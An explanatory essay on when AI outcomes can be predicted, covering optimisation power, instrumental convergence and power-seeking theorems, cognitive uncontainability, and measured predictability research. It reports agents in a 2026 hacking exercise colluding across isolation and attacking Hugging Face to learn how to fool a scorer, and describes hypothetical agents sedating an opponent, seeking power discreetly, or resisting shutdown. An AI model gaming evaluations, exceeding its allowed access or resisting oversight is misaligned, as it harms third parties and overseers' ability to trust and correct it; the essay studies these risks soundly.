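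The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar point in 1971, also using a chess computer. He distinguished three ways to predict what such a computer will do. From the physical stance, we use the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use its program and assume that it works as intended. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as a rational agent and predict its move from its beliefs and goals. Dennett thought that the best chess computers had already become too complicated for anyone, even their designers, to predict in practice from the first two stances.

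Dennett suggested that someone playing against such a machine look for the most rational move and expect the machine to play it. This method predicts actions, and it works less well when the machine can find better moves than we can. Yudkowsky argues that we can still use the intentional stance to predict who will win.

In a later example of outcome prediction from Dennett, a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian who predicted everything from physics would have to calculate every turn of the steering wheel to reach the same conclusion, and would be amazed that a human could predict this so quickly.

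In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed that we take the intentional stance when stating what an agent wants and how capable it is shortens our description of what happens by more than the length of that statement. If a hundred taxis set out from a hundred hotels, "they were all going to the airport" saves us from listing a hundred destinations. But if a coin always lands heads, saying "it wants to land heads" is no shorter than saying "it always lands heads". The answer also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky noted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to attribute goals to us, because it could model our brains as machinery.

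### Optimisation power

*Measuring Optimization Power* also proposes a way to measure how well an agent gets what it wants. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one that it actually reached. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x$ is the one reached, its optimisation power is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in } \Omega}.$$

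For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calculates that an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. An agent that gets an outcome in the best millionth of those possible has exerted about 20 bits.

The measure lets us turn a belief about ability into a forecast. Suppose we know how an agent ranks 1,048,576 outcomes, and expect it to exert at least 10 bits of optimisation. Then we expect it to achieve one of its best 1,024 outcomes, but we don't know which. An outcome can therefore be highly optimised without being the best possible. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, since there are better cars, but almost no other arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle.

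He also suggested using the measure to detect agents, since a 10-bit outcome would be a one-in-1,024 coincidence if the outcome had been picked at random. A commenter correctly objected that the evidence for an agent also depends on how likely the outcome would be if an agent were present. If we know that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one.

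A more basic problem is that the number of bits depends on how we list the outcomes. If the possible outcomes of a chess game are a win, a draw and a loss, then winning takes only $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, against any opponent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. If a player who moved at random would beat a certain opponent once in a million games, beating that opponent takes about 20 bits.

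This is better, but somebody still has to choose the default. One reader pointed out in the comments that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley but hard in a desert, so the default has to depend on where the agent is. She also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that dispenses a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher on the measure.

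The count also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Intuitively, getting the second best of three outcomes is a greater achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using numerical values instead of a ranking. But adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make one of the fixes give almost any answer, and the writers end the post without a measure they are happy with.

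Someone asked Yudkowsky how his measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth or power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. He replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in a single domain, and in the post he defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". But we don't need to separate intelligence from wealth or power to predict outcomes. A passenger with no sense of direction but enough money for a taxi will reach the airport about as reliably as a local driver.

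Yudkowsky accepted that we can't calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. He regarded the exact calculation as an ideal, like updating one's beliefs over every possible hypothesis. In practice, a forecaster will judge how reliably an agent hits its targets from its record, such as a chess player's Elo rating.

### When an outcome prediction is justified

Yudkowsky wrote that before getting into the car, he had to believe that his friend wanted him to catch his flight, could plan well enough to get him there, and knew the city. Other examples in his posts suggest further conditions.

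The observer has to know the agent's goal, at least roughly. If we don't know whether Kasparov is playing black or white, we can't say which colour will win, even if we are certain that Kasparov will. Yampolskiy accepts that the overall outcome may be predictable when the steps aren't, but adds that we often don't know a system's goals precisely.

We can try to infer an agent's goal from what it does, but then we use some of our evidence to find the goal and some to estimate the agent's ability. Only the remaining evidence can show that we were right. Sometimes a vague idea of the goal is enough. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Many goals require energy and materials, so we might predict that a capable agent will try to get them, whatever it wants. AI safety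 researchers call this instrumental convergence.

The agent also has to be competent in the relevant domain. A brilliant driver who is new to the city and has no map is a poor choice for a passenger in a hurry. The observer needs to believe that her friend knows the streets, which she can judge without knowing any of them herself.

Even a competent agent can fail if its opponents or surroundings cancel its advantage. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky wrote that he may expect an agent facing a powerful enemy to do badly, but he will expect a more intelligent agent to lose less badly. Chance can also limit how much skill matters. Intelligence doesn't help at a fair roulette wheel, but it helps a little at blackjack and a great deal at chess.

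AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, discusses a story in which an imprisoned AI says something that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts objects that somewhere along the chain, chaos would make the future impossible for any intelligence to predict. That seems right for a plan that nobody can adjust once it is under way, but chaos matters much less when the planner can make corrections along the way, as drivers do in traffic.

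Finally, the observer has to describe the outcome coarsely enough. "We'll be at the airport by six" is a safer prediction than "we'll stop outside the third door of the terminal", because the driver is trying to bring about the first and probably doesn't care about the second. It is easier to find a suitable coarse description for an agent than for a cellular automaton, because we can start from the agent's goal. For an automaton, we have to search for a description that suits its rule, and the one we find may not cover anything we want to know.

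We can still pick the wrong description of an agent's goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone driving to the supermarket is aiming for a future in which he has food. If he hears on the way that the shelves are empty, he will go somewhere else. "He will end up with food" would then be a better prediction than "he will end up at the supermarket", although both seem to describe the same goal.

### Wolfram and Yudkowsky in conversation

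In November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, a conversation of more than four hours. Its time-stamped contents list irreducibility and probabilistic prediction at an hour and three-quarters, followed by about twenty minutes on "teleological" and "mechanistic" explanations of what AI systems do. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system and the rules they follow, as in Dennett's physical and design stances, while a teleological explanation describes what the system is aiming at.

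Wolfram was wary of explanations that appeal to purpose. He pressed Yudkowsky on what it means for a machine to "want" something, and on whether the word treats machines too much like people. The two made more progress once they talked about systems that steer towards some outcomes rather than others. Predicting an outcome requires only that a system reliably brings about a certain kind of result from many different starting points, whether or not anything in it resembles a human desire.

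According to a blog post, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), Wolfram also said that he has long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than he is too. The comparison is fair if we consider only whether we can predict what something will do, since we can't work out next month's weather or Deep Blue's next move in advance. But the weather isn't steering towards any outcome, so unexpected weather helps us about as often as it hurts us, whereas Deep Blue's unexpected moves nearly always help it win.

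Wolfram and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on how an AI might acquire unintended goals. Wolfram already expected training to leave accidental quirks, and he accepted that some of these could amount to unintended goals. But he doubted that AI systems would necessarily become as goal-directed as Yudkowsky fears, and he didn't share Yudkowsky's intuition that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would be fatal to humanity. He seemed to think of possible goals as like the shapes of mollusc shells, which vary enormously and each find some place in the world.

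In his warning, Yudkowsky predicts how things would end without saying what the AI would do to get there and without knowing its goal. His prediction is justified only if nearly all goals, pursued capably enough, lead to the same broad result. If Wolfram is right that different goals would lead to very different worlds, we would have to know a particular AI's goal before we could predict what it will achieve.

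## Where predicting outcomes fails

The programmers of a chess engine know its goal because the rules of chess define a win. The designers of a trained AI system choose only what to reward during training. They have to infer the system's goal from its behavior, and it may not be consistent enough to have one.

### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Suppose a shop trains an AI agent to handle its email, and rewards the agent each evening if the inbox is empty. For a year the agent answers every customer, which fits either of two goals, answering customers or emptying the inbox. Then an update adds a "delete all" button. The agent will keep replying if its goal is to answer customers, but if its goal is to empty the inbox, it may delete their emails without answering them.

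Another year of watching wouldn't have helped. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two goals and $d$ is everything an observer has seen, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid d)}{P(g_2 \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid g_1)}{P(d \mid g_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}.$$

As long as both goals lead to the same behaviour, the first fraction on the right is 1, and her relative confidence in the two goals does not change. She can learn which goal is more likely only from a case where they lead to different actions. To test for the difference before the agent meets such a case, she has to think of one.

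A more capable agent doesn't solve this problem. If she is 70% sure the agent has the first goal, and the second would lead it to delete everything, she can be at most 70% confident that the customers will get replies. A less capable agent with the second goal might have overlooked the button. As agents improve, more of our uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about their goals.

### What most goals have in common

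The usual reply is that we can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. Whether the agent wants to answer emails or delete them, it can't do either once someone has switched it off. This is instrumental convergence again, which covers more than energy and materials. Bostrom argued that a wide range of intelligent agents are also likely to try to stay in operation and keep their present goals, because doing so would help with so many final goals. Despite his doubts about prediction, Yampolskiy goes further and writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible.

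Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proved that in many environments the best policy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards states with more power. For example, an agent at a fork can turn left, where someone will switch it off, or turn right and then choose one of three rooms. If we give each of the four endings a random value in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best ending is on the right for three-quarters of goals. With $n$ rooms the share is $n/(n+1)$, so 99 rooms makes it 99%.

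Even then, we can't say which room the agent will enter. The 99% is also a share of randomly drawn goals, and designers don't choose what to reward at random. If they have successfully trained the agent to let people switch it off, it will turn left however many rooms are on the right. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later theorems extend the result to some agents that fall short of the best policy and some that learn goals of their own.

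Several philosophers doubt that an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that if we pick an agent's desires at random, rationality only biases it towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance or preserve its desires. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents to seek so much power that they disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would help with many goals. In Thorstad's view, neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this stronger claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a nation-state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

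Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent will try to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it needn't, because abandoning a goal isn't itself a failure to do what the agent's goals require. Someone who gives up the violin isn't irrational for no longer practising. But while she still wants to play well, she has a reason to refuse a pill that would remove that desire, which fits the bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes.

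*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of convergence but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in convergence, and argues that it is more likely to predict what agents do when they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The fork suggests why. A path that leads to nearly every possible ending is the better choice for most goals, but if it leads to only a few more endings and taking it requires some sacrifice, the choice depends on the goal. So we can expect an agent with modest opportunities to avoid interruptions and pick up useful resources when this requires little sacrifice, but we can't predict from convergence alone how far it will go.

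### Good results by bad routes

Even if we know an agent's goal and the agent reaches it, we may dislike how it got there, as when a locksmith gets us into our house by breaking a window. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to every desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe.

*Real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess. A player can choose a chess move that is especially likely to fool this opponent. He can also go outside the game and annoy her, bribe her with candy or a promise to let her win future games, drug her, shoot her, switch the pieces while she isn't looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if she cheated.

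Suppose a club tells an AI agent to make sure its player wins on Saturday. Coaching him all week would give him a 70% chance, bribing his opponent 90%, and putting a sedative in her coffee 95%. If the agent cares only about the win, it will choose the sedative. The club predicts that its player will win, and he probably does. If coaching had given him a 96% chance, the same agent would have coached him. The club would have seen the same result and might have concluded that the agent was honest.

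We can't infer how likely an agent is to take a bad route from the number of bad routes. Most possible routes to the airport cross somebody's garden, but friends driving there stay on the road because they care about more than arriving. An agent that cares only about arriving doesn't have that reason to stay on the road.

One reply is to include the other things in the goal, for example by asking for a win within the rules that harms nobody. Predicting that the agent will achieve this goal also means predicting something about its route. But somebody has to word the conditions so that they cover the harmful routes, and the observer again has to infer whether the agent has acquired the longer goal. Trainers can penalise the bad routes they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this could backfire. Seeking power often produces useful results that trainers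 reward, so penalising only the cases they see might inadvertently train an agent to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is monitoring it closely.

### Strategies the observer hasn't thought of

A list of forbidden routes can include only those that somebody has imagined. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Even a program less capable than a person overall can be uncontainable, because it can surprise us by searching among options that people find hard to think about.

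An adult can keep every strategy for noughts and crosses in mind, but a program that plays it on a real computer might, in Yudkowsky's example, use the computer's transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if we can't search it for all the best strategies and can't use what we know of its workings to rule events out. Its spectrum of examples includes, in order, Go considered as pure logic, noughts and crosses played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole.

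When an agent is strongly uncontainable, we wouldn't recognise its winning strategy even if someone showed it to us. In ordinary cases of uncontainability we might, just as a chess player who overlooks a combination can usually tell that it works once he sees the moves. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking somebody in the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. He could suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, he wouldn't expect the air conditioner to work until someone explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

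This matters for anyone who reviews an agent's plans before it acts. A reviewer can catch an ordinary surprise because she sees where the plan leads once she reads it. But if the agent relies on a fact she doesn't know, she may approve a dangerous plan because she thinks it will do nothing.

Strategies we haven't thought of are a bigger problem for predictions that an agent will fail than for predictions that it will succeed. Extra options make the agent more likely to reach its goal, so a passenger can still expect to arrive if her driver knows a short cut she doesn't. But a guard who predicts that nobody can leave a building because he has locked all the doors he knows about could be wrong if there is another door.

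Predictions that an agent will fail are more trustworthy in domains we understand well. Human psychology is complicated and works in many ways we don't know about, and people have often been surprised by the tricks that influence it. A claim that no argument could persuade a certain guard to open the door is therefore weak. By contrast, we can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because a lead nucleus has 82 protons, a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus. But an agent could still get gold in other ways, such as buying it or using a particle accelerator to turn lead into minute amounts of it.

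People who expect strong uncontainability also point out that people in the 10th century couldn't anticipate the 20th, although they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th, and see little reason to think we are the first to know all the laws that matter. This is a good reason for humility, but it applies less to areas where precise theories have passed many tests. Learning more can also rule out strategies. Many alchemists hoped to make gold from cheaper metals, and chemists later found out why their methods couldn't work. The apparent absence of aliens would be harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, which *Strong uncontainability* treats as weak evidence for limits.

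### Pinball and the limits of steering

Chaos can also stop an agent from reaching its goal. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how far ahead anyone could plan on an idealised pinball table. Three round discs of radius $R$ stand in a triangle with gaps of length $L$ between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces perfectly. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

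Suppose the ball meets a disc at an angle $\theta$ from head-on. Its path then passes the centre of the disc at a distance $b = R\sin\theta$. If the launch was off by a tiny distance $db_0$, the angle is off by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its direction is $2\,d\theta$. When it has travelled at least $L$ to the next disc, it is off by

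$$db_1 \geq 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \geq \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, grows to at least $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or about 2.4 cm. This exceeds a disc's radius, so a ball that should have hit the centre may miss completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces.

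Better equipment helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine more.

Heninger argues that chaos therefore limits skill, but he also describes how professionals avoid it. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and sends it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers objected that failing to predict a system is different from failing to control it. One quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. An agent that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to plan only one bounce ahead. An error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to about half a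 millimetre, and the agent would correct it before the next bounce. If the agent only wanted a high score, it could hire a professional or open the back of the machine.

So we should expect even a superintelligence to fail if it has to get 20 bounces out of one launch, but not if it has to get a high score.

A lack of resources can limit an agent even without chaos. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that an infinitely intelligent player who could only make Go moves would still lose to an average player with enough extra stones. Another replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many resources as they can.

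### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and submit a hidden piece of data as proof. The designers estimate that about 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible, because it can be hard to tell whether a given weakness is enough to break in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with help from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

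It was foreseeable that agents with impossible tasks would try to get a passing score anyway, because AI agents had cheated before. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that in the typical public case of six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. Before she saw the evidence, she assumed the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. But she hadn't expected the scale, the messaging or the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another.

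She was also wrong about what most of the agents wanted. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to every exercise. But they had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they didn't simply submit them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI wasn't running. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what the agents wanted and how capable they were would have missed this route, unless she also knew about their mistake.

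She might also have been wrong about the result, because knowing the agents' goal was enough to predict what they would try to get but not whether they would get it. METR found that the agents never discovered a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, and METR doesn't know whether they would otherwise have succeeded.

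METR had an AI system classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Cotra's first guess had some basis, since 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts. Sixty-six wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials, which fits instrumental convergence, because these are useful for many purposes. The counts are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI systems they relied on made errors.

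Other behaviour fits instrumental convergence badly. An agent that wanted only its own passing score should have protected its own run. Instead, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances, so that the others could learn from the results, and several ended their runs early this way. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own attempts and had little to lose. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain part of this behaviour, but the investigators didn't look into it.

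The investigators could follow much of the agents' strategy afterwards, so it wasn't beyond human understanding. Some of it was also foreseeable. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Anyone who knew that could have guessed that the agents would start talking to each other again, though probably not that hundreds of them would attack another company.

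## How predictable AI systems are when measured

If Yudkowsky is right, then as AI systems get stronger, people should find their actions harder to predict and their results easier to predict. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, mostly on language models. How well they did depended heavily on whether they tried to predict a single move, a success, a rate or a long-run trend.

### Chess moves

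Most of the chess research is about machines predicting people rather than people predicting machines. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a group of neural networks, each trained to imitate human players of a particular skill level. Each network predicted the exact move more than half the time for the group of players it predicted best. The Maia networks almost always predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Leela, an engine designed to win rather than to imitate people, even when those moves were blunders. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network for all skill levels, whose average accuracy was almost two percentage points higher than that of any other model in the comparison.

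A program can play very well and still predict weaker players' moves poorly, because it looks for the best move and people often play a different one.

The programs tended to predict good human moves better than bad ones. One likely reason is that some positions have only one good move, which a strong enough predictor can find. So an agent's moves don't necessarily become harder to predict as it improves, as long as the predictor is also good at chess. But skill at chess isn't enough, because two strong engines can easily choose different moves when a position has several good ones. Two of the Maia networks chose the same move 79% of the time, while no version of Leela or of Stockfish, another engine, matched any other program's moves nearly as often.

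Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for people predicting a strong engine's moves, though it wouldn't be hard to get one. Researchers could show players of different ratings positions from engine games, ask them to name the engine's move, and plot their accuracy against the rating gap between player and engine. They could then compare the results with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence.

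Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can narrow the gap by studying (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that illustrate the concepts. This is some evidence that people can learn to predict actions that used to surprise them, since someone who has learned why a certain kind of move works will presumably expect it more often. As the imitation argument would suggest, they do it by becoming better players. But four people are too few to show how much of the gap studying can close, and a club player might have learned nothing from the same lessons.

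### Success on single questions

Predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly is a kind of outcome prediction, because a forecaster can do it without knowing the answer. People have not been good at it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies, including one in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed. It also cites Lexin Zhou and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people's predictions became unreliable as systems became more capable, and that a model's success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones in the same field.

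Programs can make these predictions too. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such a program an assessor. It estimates, from the question alone, the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Researchers often score assessors with a number called AUROC. If one question the model got right and one it got wrong are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1.

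*PredictaBoard* paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. It tested the pairs on questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam-style questions. Most of the 492 pairs scored close to 0.5, and the best came near 0.7. The paper also measured how many questions a model could still answer if it skipped those its assessor predicted it would get wrong. If the model was allowed to get 20% of the remaining questions wrong, the best pairs could keep a fair number. They could keep far fewer at 10% and almost none below 5%.

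Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, made better predictions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and added a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. If a model's ability on some scale is 2 (meaning that it succeeds half the time at level 2) and a question demands level 4, we should expect the model to fail. Assessors that used these ratings predicted the successes of 15 language models with an average AUROC of 0.84. This fell to 0.81 on tasks that were not in the assessors' training data, and to 0.75 on benchmarks that were entirely absent from it.

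Some of the improvement over PredictaBoard probably comes from the mix of questions rather than the scales, because successes are easier to tell from failures across 63 tasks of very different difficulty than within one exam. An assessor that used only general-purpose representations of each question's words, much like those in PredictaBoard, also scored about 0.80 on this collection. The scales helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word-based assessor dropped to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

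The same experiment shows how predictability changes as models get stronger. The third column of this table is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the model's overall success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Uncertainty per question | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.48 bits | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.98 bits | 0.81 | 0.78 |
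| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.86 bits | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.63 bits | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Babbage-002 is so weak that predicting it will fail is right nine times in ten. On the same tasks, a middling model's results are harder to predict than those of a very weak or a good one, just as a chess game is hardest to predict when the players' ratings are close. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, which makes their results harder to predict again.

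AUROC measures how well the assessor can tell which questions a model will fail. It was lower for o1 than for GPT-4o, especially on new benchmarks, and other models that reason at length before answering showed a similar drop. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their collection had too few questions that were hard for such models. If so, the drop doesn't show that strong models fail more erratically. It does suggest that we can be fairly sure a strong model will answer most questions on an unfamiliar benchmark correctly, but have little idea which ones it will get wrong.

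### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

An AI agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so a forecaster can try to predict which tasks are hard or which runs will fail. Recent work has made the most progress on predicting which tasks are hard. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried, 2026) predicts an agent's chance of success on a coding task for which it has no results, using features that language models extract from sources such as the problem statement, the existing code and the tests. The paper describes each agent by its language model and its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools.

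*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a coding task and reaches an AUROC of 0.841. It makes its forecast before the agent starts, yet it scores within the range of systems that monitor the agent as it works.

This is possible because a high AUROC may reflect only knowledge of which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other. A forecaster who always predicts the task's success rate gets an AUROC of 0.90, but can't tell which attempts at either task will fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also warns that AUROC-style scores can mislead, and finds that ranking whole tasks by difficulty gives a more cautious measure. When a task turns out much harder than predicted, it may be impossible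 or badly scored, as were some of the exercises behind the Hugging Face incident.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests how well agents predict their own success, both across different tasks and among attempts at the same task. Two small agents, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, did household chores in a text-based game and stated how confident they were of succeeding. With 128 tasks pooled, both had an AUROC of about 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Among attempts at the same task, the smaller agent scored 0.66 and the larger one 0.45, which is no better than guessing. The margins of error are wide (roughly 0.51 to 0.81 and 0.34 to 0.57). These agents also succeeded on only 20% and 37% of attempts, so a stronger agent might predict its own success better.

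Overall success rates are easier to predict. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) had 100 models process 500 recorded runs without taking any actions, then estimated each model's success rate from those of the models that responded most like it. On 50 new household tasks, the estimates correlated at 0.88 with the real success rates, with a typical error of 9 percentage points. Estimates based on model size alone correlated at 0.63.

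### Rare behaviour

A developer may be less interested in a model's usual success than in whether it will ever do something dangerous. Small tests are a poor guide to this. Suppose 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. A test of 100 requests will almost certainly find nothing, but the chance of at least one harmful answer to the full set is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

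Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such risks from small samples. For each request in the sample, they estimate the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at how the worst probability grows with the number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one request in $n$ reaches, they expect that for large $n$

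$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where they choose $C$ and $k$ to fit the ten worst requests in the sample. Say the worst request in 10 has a probability of $10^{-8}$, the worst in 100 has $10^{-4}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-2}$. The exponent halves each time $n$ grows tenfold, so we would forecast $10^{-1}$, or 10%, for the worst in 10,000 and about 32% for the worst in 100,000.

Researchers tested the method by generating 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measuring how likely four versions of Claude were to give a specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts were within a factor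 of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large for a method that is within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Developers would care most about the forecasts that were too low. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

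From a small sample of background instructions, Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest probability, across 100,000 sets of instructions, that Claude would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one.

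These are forecasts of a statistical tendency, and they assume that later requests will resemble the sample. A user who rewords his request after every refusal breaks that assumption. The researchers also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size, but popular models answer billions of requests.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model does fail, a forecaster would like to know whether it will fail the same way next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. One model answers 7 every time, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first model's error is all bias, since its average answer is wrong and its answers never vary. The second model's error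 is all variance, since its average answer is right but its individual answers are scattered. In general,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and *error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A third model that answers 6 and 12 equally often has an average of 9, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 9, and its error-incoherence is 90%. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a similar formula for probabilities, and for coding tasks they record which tests the code passes.)

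The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were less consistent.

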